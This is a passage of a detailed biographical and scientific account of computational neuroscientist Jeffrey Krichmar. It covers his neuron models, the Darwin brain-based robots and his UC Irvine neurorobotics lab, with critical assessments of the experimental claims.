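# Jeffrey L. Krichmar: career, robots and views on brain-inspired machines

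## From industrial software to computational neuroscience, 1981–1999

Jeffrey L. Krichmar is a computer scientist and computational neuroscientist at the University of California, Irvine, where he has run a robotics laboratory since 2008. He builds neurorobots, which are robots controlled by a simulated nervous system that copies some aspect of a real brain. He joined his first robotics group fairly late, after writing missile and air traffic software, working on eye tracking, simulating a single brain cell in great detail and helping write a program that grows artificial neurons much as graphics software grows trees.

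In Conduct Science's interview *Under the Microscope with Dr. Jeffrey Krichmar*, Krichmar said he puts model brains in robots because brains don't work without bodies. What an animal does changes what it senses next, and a model that runs only in a computer misses that loop. A robot also lets him read out every simulated neuron and connection while the machine moves and learns, which he said researchers can't do with a living animal. He thought animals' nervous systems might be a good pattern for more intelligent machines because animals cope with the world so well.

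### Neurons as equations

A neuron keeps a small voltage across its outer membrane. Branching fibres called dendrites collect signals from other neurons, and each signal raises or lowers the voltage slightly. If the voltage passes a threshold, channels in the membrane open, charged atoms flow through, and the voltage rises sharply and falls back within a few thousandths of a second. This pulse, or spike, travels along the cell's output fibre to the synapses, its junctions with other cells.

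The standard way to simulate this goes back to Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley's model of the giant nerve fibre of the squid. In outline it is one equation for the voltage *V*:

*C* d*V*/d*t* = *I* − Σ *gᵢ* (*V* − *Eᵢ*)

Here *C* is the membrane's capacity to hold charge and *I* is the incoming current. Each type of channel *i* has a conductance *gᵢ*, which measures how far those channels are open, and a voltage *Eᵢ* towards which they pull *V*. The computer calculates how much *V* changes over a tiny time step, adds the change, and repeats. A detailed model divides the cell into hundreds of compartments and does this for each.

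A synapse can be modeled much more simply, often as a single number, the weight, which sets how strongly one cell's spike affects the next cell. A learning rule changes the weights with experience. The best-known rule raises a weight when the cells on both sides are active together; others lower it. Krichmar told Conduct Science that the equations for neurons and synapses are "not that bad". It is harder to simulate 100,000 neurons fast enough to keep up with a moving robot.

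Computational neuroscience uses such models to study how the brain computes, as distinct from how it is put together. In *Qualitative Reasoning as a Modeling Tool for Computational Neuroscience*, Hunter, Krichmar and Olds (1997) described two camps. One solved differential equations for realistic cells, which took a lot of computer time. The other built large artificial neural networks out of very simple units and left out much of the biology, including the timing of signals. Krichmar's early research sought an approach between the two.

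### Missiles, air traffic and eye movements

After two years at Brandeis University, Krichmar moved to the University of Massachusetts at Amherst and took a bachelor's degree in computer science in 1983. A master's in the same subject followed at George Washington University in 1991, then a doctorate in computational science and informatics at George Mason University in Virginia in 1997. Most of the years around these degrees went to industry, as he sets out in his *Curriculum Vitae*:

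| Years | Employer | Work |
|---|---|---|
| 1984–89 | Raytheon | Training, simulation and communications software for the PATRIOT air-defence missile; radar and infrared-seeker software |
| 1988–89 | Mitsubishi Heavy Industries, Japan | Consultant on PATRIOT command-and-control software |
| 1991–93 | IBM Federal Systems | Software for the US government's Advanced Automation System for air traffic control |
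| 1993–94 | Loral | The same air traffic system |
| 1994–99 | Pulse Medical Instruments | Chief scientist: eye-tracking software and the detection of fatigue and drug use from eye movements |

The short biography accompanying Krichmar's talk *Neurorobotics* credits him with "15 years as a software engineer". That matches the full span from 1984 to 1999, but he was a master's student and teaching assistant from 1989 to 1991, which leaves about thirteen years in industry. He spent five of those as chief scientist at Pulse Medical, while also finishing a doctorate and then holding university posts. He lists his title as software engineer for about eight years. The biography is therefore generous, but he did know large engineering projects well before he knew any neuroscience.

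They gave him experience with real-time and embedded systems. In real-time software, even a correct answer is useless if it arrives too late. A radar program fails, for example, if it needs two seconds to work out where a missile was one second ago. Embedded software runs inside a larger machine, on whatever processor, memory and power that machine can spare. The programmer has to plan for the slowest case as well as the usual one, because events continue while the program computes.

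A robot with a simulated brain has the same problem, because the program must update every neuron in time for the next movement while images keep arriving from the camera. In *Neurorobotics*, Krichmar (2018) recalled that as a new PhD he was more interested in how organisms behave under natural conditions than in the neuron anatomy he was working on, and that he thought his industrial background might help him study that behavior.

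### A neuron without the arithmetic

Krichmar defended his dissertation, "A Computational Model of Cerebellar Saccadic Control", on 1 May 1997. Saccades are the rapid jumps that the eyes make from one point to another, several times a second when someone reads. A saccade is over too quickly for vision to correct it on the way, so the brain has to get the command right beforehand, and keep it right as the eye muscles tire or weaken. The cerebellum, a densely folded structure at the back of the brain, does much of this calibration. (It can't have hurt that Krichmar's employer measured eye movements for a living. He shares a 1997 patent on a system for detecting the pupil.)

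The Purkinje cells, which carry the output of the cerebellum's outer layer, matter most here. Each has a very large, flat tree of dendrites and two kinds of excitatory input. Thousands of thin parallel fibres each have a weak effect, while a single climbing fibre wraps around the dendrites and has an effect strong enough to set off a burst called a complex spike. Around 1970, David Marr and James Albus proposed that the climbing fibre carries a teaching signal. In the version that became standard, it fires when a movement has gone wrong, and the parallel-fibre synapses that were active at the time weaken, a change called long-term depression. *Models of the Cerebellum and Motor Learning* (Houk, Buckingham and Barto, 1996) begins its review of the field with Marr's and Albus's papers.

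Testing such ideas in a realistic network required simulating many Purkinje cells, and even one took a lot of computation. Krichmar worked on a model cell that needed less computation with James Olds and Lawrence Hunter, whom Academic Tree's *Jeffrey L. Krichmar, Ph.D*, an online genealogy of researchers, lists as his graduate adviser. Their method came from artificial intelligence, where Benjamin Kuipers had published an algorithm in 1986 for reasoning about physical systems without exact numbers.

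A qualitative description of the water level in a bath with the tap running needs only a direction (rising, falling or steady) and a position relative to a few landmarks such as "empty" and "full". That is often enough to predict what happens next. But if someone pulls the plug, water is both entering and leaving, and the description no longer determines whether the level rises or falls. Such ambiguities arise constantly in qualitative reasoning, and a neuron has many of them because a dozen kinds of channel pull its voltage up and down.

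Hunter and colleagues resolved the competing influences on the voltage by giving each a small whole-number weight, based on how abundant that channel is in that part of the cell. In the cell body, the fast sodium channels, which raise the voltage, got a weight of 40, and the main potassium channels, which lower it again, got 10. The program adds up the weighted influences and changes the voltage accordingly.

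The voltage drifts below its threshold until enough input pushes it over and starts a spike. Sodium channels open and drive the voltage up to its peak. There they shut off while potassium channels open, and the voltage falls to its minimum. For a short time no new spike is possible, and for a little longer only a strong input can produce one. Nearly all of this can be computed with only integer addition, subtraction and table lookups.

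To test the shortcut, they copied a Purkinje cell that Erik De Schutter and James Bower had built in GENESIS, a standard simulator that solves the full equations. The copy had 1,600 compartments and the same types of channel. On a 75 MHz Pentium PC, GENESIS took 464 minutes to simulate five seconds of the cell's activity, and the qualitative neuron took 189. A simplified version took 138 minutes with chemically active spines (the small knobs on dendrites where parallel fibres make contact) and 65 with passive ones.

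That is a speedup of between two and a half and seven times, partly because the qualitative cells skipped the equations for how current spreads passively along a dendrite. The evidence for accuracy is also weaker than it looks. The program produces landmarks and directions, so the team wrote a second program that replaced them with realistic voltages for display. Their graphs therefore show spike times that the model produced, with the shape of each spike added afterwards. Krichmar's seminar abstract, *Qualitative Reasoning as a Modeling Tool for Computational Neuroscience*, gave average firing rates of 36 spikes a second for the full version and 59 for a simplified one. It put both within the physiological range, but a range that wide isn't a very demanding test.

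Changing the weights mostly made no difference to the output, and the simplified model worked with every weight set to one. Hunter and colleagues saw this as a similarity to real neurons, which stay stable under many kinds of disturbance. They may be right, but it also means that the model's good behaviour is little evidence of whether the weights were correct.

The purpose of reducing the computation needed for each neuron was to simulate many of them. In 1997 Krichmar, Hunter, Olds and the neuroscientist Giorgio Ascoli used the method to build a network of 256 neurons, with about 300,000 compartments in all, that simulated a saccade task. Its Purkinje cells fired in bursts like those recorded from animals during saccades. More provocatively, the network could correct its errors, both rapidly and gradually, when the climbing fibres fired at regular intervals and carried no information about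 the error. If the cerebellum works like that, information about errors must reach it by some other route, and the climbing fibres act more like a clock than a teaching signal. The simulation shows that such learning is possible, but falls far short of showing that brains learn this way. W. Thomas Thach and J. G. Keating had already reported in 1995 that complex spikes in an awake monkey come at random intervals, which is hard to reconcile with the idea of a clock.

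None of these models was nearly fast enough to control a robot. Even the fastest single-cell model took 65 minutes to simulate five seconds of activity, 780 times slower than real time.

### Growing neurons from rules

Krichmar's other project at George Mason was about the shape of neurons. Ascoli, a biochemist by training, led a computational neuroanatomy group at the university's Krasnow Institute for Advanced Study. Krichmar later described their partnership as that of a brilliant scientist and "a fairly skilled computer programmer".

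Anatomists usually store a traced neuron as a long list of cylinders, each with its position, its diameter and the cylinder it grows from. The list is exact but describes only one cell. Averages over many cells are easier to grasp, but nobody can rebuild a neuron from them. In *L-Neuron*, Ascoli and Krichmar (2000) presented a program that avoids both problems. It builds on Dean Hillman's suggestion in the 1970s that a handful of local measurements might be enough to regrow an entire dendrite.

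Hillman's recipe starts with a stem of a certain diameter. The stem grows to a certain length, tapering as it goes. If it is still thicker than a threshold at the end, it splits in two, and each daughter branch repeats the procedure as though it were a new stem. If it is thinner, it grows a last stretch and stops. The diameters at a split follow a rule from the neuroscientist Wilfrid Rall:

*D*ⁿ = *d*₁ⁿ + *d*₂ⁿ

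where *D* is the parent's diameter, *d*₁ and *d*₂ are the daughters', and *n* is about 1.5 in Rall's theory. Take a stem 2 micrometres thick, with equal daughters, no taper and a threshold of 1 micrometre. The first split gives two branches of 1.26 micrometres. Both are above the threshold, so they split again, into four branches of 0.79, and there the tree ends.

L-Neuron draws each value at random from the distribution anatomists have measured in real cells, because fixed values would make every tree identical. It can therefore generate any number of different but recognisable Purkinje cells. It includes two later variants of Hillman's recipe, places the branches in three dimensions, and has a setting that makes dendrites lean in one direction or away from the cell body, which botanical modellers had used to imitate wind and gravity. The "L" stands for Lindenmayer systems, a formalism for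 drawing plants by repeated rules. Hunter suggested it.

A few lines of statistics could in this way stand in for megabytes of tracings. Ascoli and Krichmar proposed a good way to check whether the statistics capture everything important, which was to compare grown cells with real ones on features the recipe never uses, such as the overall size of the tree or how lopsided its forks are. They had not yet made that full comparison in the paper, and they conceded that a tool for single cells was less suited to studying how neurons connect into networks. Modellers nevertheless used L-Neuron to grow virtual cells from measurements of 19 real ones for *Toward a full-scale computational model of the rat dentate gyrus*, published in 2012.

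In *Effects of dendritic morphology on CA3 pyramidal cell electrophysiology*, Krichmar, Nasuto and colleagues (2002) tested whether a neuron's shape affects how it fires. They took three-dimensional tracings of one type of cell from the hippocampus, a region important for memory, and simulated them all with the same channels spread evenly over the membrane, so any difference in firing had to come from the shape. The differences were large. Cells with bigger dendritic trees needed more input before they began to fire in bursts. They burst less often, but their spikes were closer together within each burst. The pattern of branching also seemed to affect how long a burst lasted.

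Holding the channels constant isolates the effect of shape, but real cells differ in their channels too. In a 2008 model of the same cell type, archived as ModelDB's *CA3 pyramidal neuron*, different amounts of potassium conductance produced three firing patterns seen in experiments. The constant-channel experiment shows that shape can change how a neuron fires, but not how much of the variety in a living hippocampus is due to shape.

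### The advertisement

Krichmar had left Virginia by the time the hippocampus study appeared. Late in 1998 he saw an opening for a postdoctoral fellow at the Keck Machine Psychology Laboratory, part of The Neurosciences Institute in La Jolla, California. The Nobel laureate Gerald Edelman's group had been building brain-controlled machines there for years. Krichmar contacted Olaf Sporns, who was listed as the contact for the post. Sporns was encouraging and suggested an interview, and Krichmar went to La Jolla for it in December.

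## The Neurosciences Institute and the Darwin robots, 1999–2007

Krichmar got the job and moved to La Jolla in 1999. Edelman had founded the Neurosciences Institute, which built robots to test his theory of the brain, Neural Darwinism. By 2006 he was also planning a conscious artifact, a machine built to be conscious.

### Selection, reentry and value

Edelman had shared a Nobel Prize in 1972 for working out the structure of antibodies, and his theory of the brain follows the logic of immunology. The body makes a vast number of different antibodies rather than designing one for each new germ, and the cells whose antibodies happen to fit then multiply. Edelman thought brains worked in a similar way. During development, neurons form more connections than they need and lose many of them, which leaves each brain with its own varied stock of circuits. Experience then strengthens the groups of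 neurons that turn out to be useful, without a teacher having to supply the right answers. Krichmar recalled a phrase that drove the institute's work, "the world is an unlabeled place", meaning that an animal has to find out for itself which things belong together.

Edelman also needed to explain how separate parts of the brain coordinate their activity. Some visual areas respond mostly to colour and others mostly to shape, yet people see one red ball. His answer was reentry, ongoing two-way signalling between groups of neurons. The groups that respond to "red" and "round" keep influencing each other until their activity is linked, so no master area has to combine the colour and shape.

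Selection also needs a criterion, which in Edelman's theory comes from value systems. These are brain structures that broadcast a signal when something important happens, such as finding food or hitting a wall. Connections active around that time then change more than they otherwise would. Krichmar later spent years at Irvine replacing this single signal with several, modelled on different brain chemicals.

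Animal experiments could only partly test these ideas, because researchers could record from at most a few hundred neurons during a task (Krichmar and Edelman, 2005, *Brain-Based Devices for the Study of Nervous Systems*). Krichmar wrote in a seminar abstract, *Machine psychology*, that modellers who invent their model's environment may leave out important details without noticing. Using a robot in a real room also guards against this error.

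### The team and its machines

The first three Darwins existed only in software. Darwin IV had a body by 1992, and Darwin V, which Almassy, Edelman and Sporns described in 1998, could learn preferences and predict the value of objects. Krichmar wrote that this was what he had dreamed of doing, but the group had a ten-year head start. Fox (2005) therefore gave him too much credit in the *New Scientist* feature *The robot that thinks like you*, which described the whole line of robots up to Darwin VII as the work of Krichmar and his colleagues.

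The institute called its machines brain-based devices. Staff were not allowed to say "robot", on the theory that robots had fixed behaviour and these machines learned. Krichmar admitted that this sometimes caused confusion "and even derision".

Krichmar decided to join the institute partly because he met Jim Snook, a self-taught engineer who kept the machines running. Sporns later moved to Indiana University. Anil Seth, Jeffrey McKinstry and Jason Fleischer worked with Krichmar on later robots. Douglas Nitz brought detailed knowledge of the rat hippocampus, and Eugene Izhikevich worked on mathematical models of neurons.

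Krichmar's *Curriculum Vitae* lists him as a postdoctoral fellow at the institute from 1999 to 2011 and a senior fellow from 2011 to 2007. Both 2011s should presumably be 2001. His short biographies omit the postdoctoral stage and list him as a senior fellow from 1999 to 2007, which fits with his starting at Irvine in 2008.

### Darwin VII and the striped blocks

Krichmar introduced Darwin VII at a conference in 2000. The robot, which Fox thought looked like a trashcan, drove around a black pen scattered with 6-centimetre metal cubes. Some cubes had stripes on top and conducted electricity well, while others had white blobs and conducted it badly. The team treated good conductivity as a good taste. A lamp on the robot also made nearby cubes emit a tone, at 3.9 kilohertz for the striped cubes and 3.3 kilohertz for the others.

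The robot started with a few instincts. It drove forward, backed away from the walls, steered towards bright objects and picked up any cube that entered its gripper, where electrical contacts measured the taste. A good taste set off an approach response and a bad one made it back away. It had to learn to recognise the cubes before tasting them.

The details come from the supplement to Edelman's *Learning in and from Brain-Based Devices* (2007). About five times a second, a cluster of up to 12 ordinary PCs received sensor readings by radio, updated the whole simulated brain, adjusted its connections and sent back motor commands. The brain had about 20,000 units and a little under half a million connections. The units, often called neurons, were far simpler than the Purkinje cell of Krichmar's doctoral work. Each was a single number between 0 and 1 that represented the average firing of about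 100 neurons over a fifth of a second.

The program first reduced the camera image to a grid of 64 by 64 points. Three maps of the same size then marked where the image contained blobs, horizontal lines and vertical lines. These maps fed a smaller area of 784 units, modelled on the inferotemporal cortex, which in animals responds to different kinds of object. Active units in this area suppressed others around them, so each kind of cube produced its own patchy pattern. The connections into the area changed with experience. Because the robot was moving, it saw the same stripes from many distances and angles, and learned to treat these views as one thing. The program processed sound in a similar way. Each ear had 64 units tuned to frequencies between 2.9 and 4.2 kilohertz, which fed an auditory area of 784 units.

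Two motor areas of 18 units each, one for approaching and one for backing away, competed for control of the robot. The robot acted when one area's activity exceeded the other's by 0.3. At first only taste could produce such a difference, because its connections were strong and fixed, while those from the visual and auditory areas started weak and could change.

The value system had just four units. A taste activated them, and their signal spread through the network over nine update cycles, with its strongest effect about a second after it began. It acted as a multiplier on learning. In outline, the strength *c* of a connection changed by

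Δ*c* = *V* [*η* *s*₁ *F*(*s*₂) − *ε*(*c* − *c*₀)]

where *V* is the value signal, *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the activities of the sending and receiving units, and *η* sets the speed of learning. The function *F* is negative when the receiving unit is weakly active and positive when it is strongly active, so the rule weakens some connections and strengthens others. The last term slowly pulls the connection back to its starting strength *c*₀.

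When the robot picks up a striped cube, the visual area shows the stripe pattern, the good taste strongly activates the approach area, and *V* rises a moment later. Connections from the stripe pattern to the approach area therefore grow stronger. After enough striped cubes, the sight of stripes alone triggers the approach.

The team ran this experiment with seven "subjects", which shared one body and the same overall anatomy but started with different random connections. After ten cubes of each kind, they responded correctly more than 90 per cent of the time, gripping striped cubes and backing away from blobs without tasting them. Psychologists call this first-order conditioning, in which a neutral signal becomes associated with something that already matters, in this case the taste.

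*Machine Psychology* (Krichmar, 2002) also reported second-order conditioning, in which the robot learns a new signal through one it has already learned. This could happen because sights and sounds had changeable connections to the value system as well as to the motor areas. Once the robot had linked a tone with a good taste, the tone could activate the value system without any taste, and the robot could learn about a pattern it saw at the same time. Later experiments swapped the good and bad tastes to test whether the robots could reverse what they had learned.

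Darwin VII learned which pattern went with which taste, and to recognise a pattern from different positions. Edelman took the robot as a demonstration that a machine can sort the world into categories without advance instruction. That is a bit generous, because the designers gave it detectors for blobs, horizontal lines and vertical lines, then put it in a pen where everything of interest had blobs or stripes on it. It hardly had to discover those features for itself. Fox's remark that it had mastered the abilities of an 18-month-old baby isn't worth taking seriously.

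The evidence for selection is similarly mixed. Krichmar found that the subjects behaved alike although their connections changed in highly individual ways, as Neural Darwinism predicts. But almost any networks that start with random connections and learn from their own histories will end up with different connections, so the result doesn't favour Edelman's theory over others. In 2004, Seth, McKinstry, Edelman and Krichmar tested reentry more directly, using another robot to study whether two-way connections could bind an object's features together by synchronising the neural activity that represents them.

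### Darwin X and the hidden platform

Darwin VII could learn that stripes tasted good, but it could not remember a sequence of events, so the group turned to the hippocampus. Krichmar told Conduct Science in an interview that a model of the region was a dream of the institute's director. Krichmar and Nitz worked closely on the anatomy to make sure the model had the right connections.

They tested it on a version of the Morris water maze. In the original, a rat swims in a tank of cloudy water until it comes across a platform just below the surface. Rats swim well but dislike it, so over repeated trials they learn to use landmarks around the room to head straight for the platform. Krichmar's group, who "didn't want to make a submarine robot", built a dry version in a black 16-by-14-foot enclosure with coloured paper strips on the walls. The platform was a two-foot circle of shiny black paper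 on the black floor. The robot's camera couldn't pick it out, and its infrared sensor could detect it only at close range.

Darwin X had about 100,000 units in 50 areas and about 1.5 million connections, though Edelman's main article gives 90,000 and 1.4 million. One visual stream carried the colours of the strips and another their widths, while 360 units tracked the robot's heading by counting the turns of its wheels. All this fed a model of the entorhinal cortex, the gateway to the hippocampus. From there, signals could reach the region CA1 directly by the perforant path, or through the dentate gyrus and CA3 by the trisynaptic pathway.

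CA1 fed the motor system and the value system, and on those connections the robot learned from changes in its expectations. In open floor the learning signal was

*TD*(*t*) = *S*(*t*) − *S*(*t* − *τ*)

where *S* is the activity of the value system and *τ* is 13 update cycles, or about two and a half seconds. If the robot moved somewhere that seemed more promising than where it had just been, *TD* was positive and the connections responsible grew stronger. On the platform, an actual reward of 1 took the place of *S*(*t*). Hitting a wall weakened the connections. Over many trials the promise of the platform spread backwards to the places that led to it. This is temporal difference learning, a standard method in machine learning too.

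Every 39 cycles the robot stopped and looked in three directions, waiting three seconds at each. It then chose one at random, with the odds strongly favouring the direction that produced the most activity in its motor units. If one direction produced 0.05 more activity than another, the robot was about seven times as likely to choose it.

Nine subjects with slightly different networks each had 16 trials, four from each of four starting points, with a limit of 1,000 seconds. The median search time fell from 532 seconds in the first four trials to 224 in the last four, a statistically significant improvement of about 2.4 times. Fox reported a somewhat larger, threefold gain between the first attempt and the tenth. The times seem long for a small room because they include all the stopping and looking. Edelman also reported a better test of memory, borrowed from rat experiments. When the team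 removed the platform, trained robots concentrated their search on the spot where it had been.

All nine learned the task, each in a different way. Some drove straight to the platform, while others bounced off the walls on the way. Some kept repeating the same behavior, while others explored.

Some units in the simulated hippocampus began to fire only when the robot was in a particular part of the enclosure, like the place cells neuroscientists had known in rats since 1971. Krichmar, Nitz and colleagues (2005), in *Characterizing functional hippocampal pathways in a brain-based device*, stressed that they had not built these responses in. They had, however, built in the sense of direction and the wiring of the hippocampus, so it would be fairer to say that place cells emerge from that anatomy once it receives landmarks and self-movement signals. The result is still interesting, and a hand-drawn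 map in the robot's memory couldn't have produced it.

### Tracing a memory backwards

The team could now investigate why a given place cell fired. Their method, backtracing, starts with one CA1 unit that was active at a particular moment. The program finds which units with connections to it were active just before, then which units had driven those, and repeats the step until it reaches the sensory input.

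Trees for the same place cell differed from trial to trial, even when the robot passed through the same spot facing the same way. Edelman called this degeneracy, the ability of different structures to produce the same result, and suggested that it might be common in living brains too. Krichmar thought it depended partly on using a real robot, because unreliable sensors and a noisy room meant the robot never saw quite the same scene twice.

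For the traffic between whole regions, the group used a method from economics called Granger causality. One first predicts a signal *Y* from its own past, then adds the past of another signal *X*:

*Y*ₜ = Σ *a*ₖ *Y*ₜ₋ₖ + *e*ₜ

*Y*ₜ = Σ *a*′ₖ *Y*ₜ₋ₖ + Σ *b*ₖ *X*ₜ₋ₖ + *e*′ₜ

If the errors *e*′ are reliably smaller than *e*, then *X* "Granger-causes" *Y*. This doesn't prove that *X* causes *Y*, since a third signal may drive both. In an animal, that signal could come from an area without an electrode, but Darwin X had no unrecorded areas.

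With this method, Krichmar and his co-workers found that CA1 relied more on the long trisynaptic pathway while the robot was learning new places and routes, and more on the direct perforant path once they were familiar. Conduct Science wrongly said in its introduction to the interview that this work had led to "the now accepted model of hippocampal function", a claim Krichmar doesn't make in the interview. The robot's wiring came from existing studies of rodents. The leading theory of the hippocampus goes back to the 1971 work of David Marr, whose ideas about the cerebellum Krichmar had encountered as a student. Brun and colleagues had also shown in 2002 that rats keep place cells in CA1 after losing the input from CA3.

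Darwin X added a prediction about when each pathway matters, and the evidence from animals is mixed. In 2008, Nakashiba and colleagues blocked the output of CA3 in mice. As predicted, the mice could no longer learn a new setting from a single experience, but they also had trouble recalling a familiar one from partial cues, which doesn't fit the prediction. More recent recordings from mice suggest that direct input from the entorhinal cortex helps to form new activity in CA1 as the animal learns where a reward is. In the robot, that task depended mainly on the trisynaptic pathway. The wiring is also unsettled, as UC Irvine has since announced the discovery of further connections into CA3 that regulate this pathway.

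### Whiskers, traffic cones and soccer

Darwin XI, which Fleischer, Krichmar and others described in 2007, used the hippocampus model in a plus-shaped maze and added whiskers, a compass and a laser range finder. Its behaviour and place cells stayed stable when the team disabled one or more of its senses. A cerebellar model by McKinstry, Edelman and Krichmar (2006) learned to steer a robot along curved paths. At first, reflexes turned the robot away just before a collision. The model gradually learned which visual motion preceded these near-collisions, so the robot could turn earlier. The model's climbing fibres carried an error signal, unlike those in Krichmar's 1997 eye-movement network.

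The group also built a soccer-playing robot on a Segway, a two-wheeled scooter, at the suggestion of the US military research agency DARPA. Edelman reported that it won all five games against a Carnegie Mellon team at the 2005 U.S. Open RoboCup in Atlanta, and credited this largely to its ability to learn before the match. Learning may well have helped, but the robot also used conventional programs for some of its reflexes and had a human teammate, so five wins against one opponent aren't enough to determine how much the simulated brain contributed.

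### Did the robots need so many neurons?

When Krichmar gave talks during these years, someone always asked why his robots needed such large networks. The question was a good one, because Dario Floreano's group in Switzerland was evolving tiny networks that could steer robots through mazes, and other engineers had built legged machines that walked with little or no control, relying mostly on the shape of their legs. Stephen Muggleton, a computer scientist at Imperial College London, told Fox that progress might come faster from "well-defined mathematical processes" inspired by the brain but not copied from it.

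Krichmar's practical answer was that vision takes a lot of units, because a model that keeps the layout of the visual system needs one for every feature at every point in the image. A comparable model that used whiskers was a tenth of the size. Darwin VII is consistent with this, since the reduced camera image and the three feature maps account for more than 16,000 of its 20,000 units. But this also supports much of the objection, because the part that learned to prefer stripes was small, and a modest program could have sorted the cubes if that had been the whole purpose.

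His other answer was that the purpose was to study brains. Edelman used to ask his staff what they would call the brain's most important feature if he held a gun to their heads. Izhikevich said the neuron. Krichmar always said anatomy, because a brain can work across a wide range of neural activity, while a stroke in one key area can leave a person in a vegetative state. The stroke example shows that people need the area, but not that a robot does. The argument is convincing for Darwin X, though, because comparing the two routes into CA1 required a network that had both. Researchers would have learned nothing about the hippocampus from a smaller controller that found the platform just as quickly.

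By 2018, Krichmar reported, people no longer asked the question. Deep learning, which trains networks with many layers on large amounts of data, had made large networks respectable. It had done much less to make modeling brain anatomy respectable, because most deep learning networks bear little resemblance to the layout of any brain.

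## The robotics laboratory at UC Irvine, 2008 to the present

Krichmar moved to the University of California, Irvine, in 2008. He joined the departments of Cognitive Sciences and Computer Science and founded the Cognitive Anteater Robotics Laboratory, or CARL. (The anteater is the university's mascot.) He could now call his machines robots. Some of those he built there had far fewer simulated neurons than the Darwins, and several worked outdoors.

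Sources differ on Krichmar's early rank at UC Irvine. His CV lists only "Professor", from 2008 to the present. *Jeffrey L. Krichmar*, a Nour Foundation speaker profile apparently written for a symposium in May 2009, describes him as an assistant professor. *CARL and the Brain*, a 2009 article in the student newspaper New University, describes him as an associate professor. He presumably rose through the ranks and kept only the last one on his CV. By late 2026, UC Irvine's directory listed him as Professor Emeritus, so the CV is out of date on this point too.

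### Several value signals instead of one

Darwin VII learned from a single value signal, but vertebrate brains have several. In a process called neuromodulation, small groups of cells release dopamine, serotonin, acetylcholine or noradrenaline over wide areas of the brain, changing how other neurons respond and learn. In Krichmar's simplified scheme, dopamine is linked to reward and novelty, serotonin to harm and risk, and acetylcholine and noradrenaline to attention. He wanted to find out whether these signals could control a robot.

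Krichmar built the first CARL robot, CARL-1, with Brian Cox, a former Hollywood animatronics engineer who had worked on *Godzilla* and Steven Spielberg's *A.I.* According to UC Irvine's *I, CARL* (2008), its network had more than 50,000 neurons and nearly two million connections. The robot had mouse ears, whiskers and a tail in honour of the rats at UC San Diego whose behaviour the Irvine team wanted it to reproduce. Andrea Chiba, Douglas Nitz and Angela Yu had trained those rats to seek flashing lights for a Honey Nut Cheerio.

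CARL-1 drove around a floor of 25 tiles that lit up in four colours. Its software delivered a reward signal for green and a punishment signal for red. The robot learned to look for green tiles, avoid red ones and ignore blue and magenta while the lights kept changing. Cox and Krichmar (2009), in *Neuromodulation as a robot controller*, presented such signals as a general way to focus a robot on what matters and make it respond quickly. The floor was an easy test of this strategy, since a few lines of ordinary code could sort four colours. The comparison with rats was more interesting, but CARL-1 did not yet have the attention systems that the San Diego group was recording.

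In another New University quotation, Krichmar almost certainly meant that the rat, not CARL, got around "far better than any robot out there". The newspaper had inserted the robot's name in brackets in a sentence about rats.

### Anxious and curious in twelve neurons

Four years later, Krichmar (2013) used a smaller network of 12 neurons in *A neurorobotic platform to test the influence of neuromodulatory signaling*. The robot was an iRobot Create, a relative of the Roomba vacuum cleaner, fitted with a laser range finder and a small laptop.

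Three of CarlRoomba's neurons respond to events. A narrow object nearby excites the dopamine neuron, a bright light excites the serotonin neuron, and a bump excites both. Dopamine favours two behaviours that Krichmar called curious, heading for open space and approaching an object. Serotonin favours two anxious ones, following the wall and looking for the docking station. Each behaviour has its own neuron in a simplified frontal cortex, and the most active neuron determines what the robot does if its activity exceeds 0.67. Otherwise the robot continues its current behaviour.

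Serotonin also suppresses dopamine, but not vice versa. The behaviour neurons inhibit the chemical system that excited them, so its activity falls once the robot has responded. The last three neurons represent acetylcholine and noradrenaline and filter out repeated events. Each time an event recurs, its connection to the filter drops to a quarter of its strength and then slowly recovers, so a robot that keeps bumping along a wall soon stops reacting to the bumps.

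Apart from the event neurons, which are simply on or off, every neuron's activity *n* lies between 0 and 1:

*n* = 1 / (1 + exp(−*gI*)), with *I* = *b* + Σ *wⱼnⱼ* + *pn*′ + *T*

Here *g* sets how sharply the neuron responds to its input *I*. *I* is the sum of a baseline *b*, the activities *nⱼ* of connected neurons, each multiplied by its weight *wⱼ*, a fraction *p* of the neuron's own previous activity *n*′, and a background level *T*. Only the dopamine and serotonin neurons have a *T*, which works rather like a mood. An event that passes the filter multiplies *T* by 1.25. In cycles without such an event, *T* moves back towards 1 by 1/*τ* of the remaining distance.

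A cycle took about a second. Provided nothing else happens, roughly a tenth of a rise in serotonin remains after 110 seconds when *τ* is 50, and almost half remains when *τ* is 150. Krichmar changed *τ* to imitate slower or faster removal of each chemical from the brain.

Krichmar based his test on the open-field test for rodents, which usually stay near the walls of an unfamiliar space before venturing into the middle. The robot spent four minutes in a dark plywood arena of 3.7 square metres, with its dock in a corner and an object in the centre. About halfway through, the lights came on for ten seconds as a stressful event. He ran each setting five times.

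| Setting | Behaviour after the light |
|---|---|
| Both *τ* = 50 | Stayed near the dock and walls for 50 seconds; by 100 seconds, explored more than half the time |
| Serotonin *τ* = 150 | Stayed anxious to the end |
| Serotonin *τ* = 1 | Reacted briefly, then explored much more than normal |
| Dopamine *τ* = 150 | Reacted, but took more risks than normal |
| Dopamine *τ* = 1 | Considerably more anxious than normal |
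| No cortical inhibition of serotonin | Stayed anxious to the end |
| No cortical inhibition of dopamine | Ignored the light in about half the trials |

Much of this follows from the design. Krichmar connected light to serotonin and serotonin to wall-following, then chose *τ* so that events would have lasting effects, so more serotonin was unlikely to make the robot bolder. The matches with animals are also qualitative. One is with mice that lack one type of serotonin receptor, which spend less time in the centre of the arena.

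Krichmar also reported the mismatches, which are more informative. Rats on a diet that lowered their serotonin became more anxious in the open field, while the robot became less so. He suggested that the diet lowers serotonin only moderately in rats, and that a smaller change to *τ* might remove the difference. Damage to the medial prefrontal cortex, the area that restrains serotonin in the model, did not make rats more anxious in the open field, which counts against the model's most dramatic result. He thought a later version would need to learn, because the same damage did increase anxiety in rats that had been taught to fear something.

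UC Irvine's *Neurotic robots act more human* (2014) collected coverage of the robot from five outlets and quoted Krichmar's comment to Discovery that artificial systems were "far more brittle than biology". The following year, in *Cognitive Anteater Robotics Laboratory (CARL)*, Krichmar (2015) showed one of these articles on a slide titled "It's called Neurorobotic not Neurotic".

### Finding a route by waiting for a spike

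The lab's path planner uses spiking neurons for a more practical job. Filip Ponulak and John Hopfield proposed planning with waves of spikes in 2012, in *Rapid, parallel path planning by propagating wavefronts of spiking neural activity*. Krichmar published his version in 2016, and his student Tiffany Hwu was first author of a fuller one in 2018.

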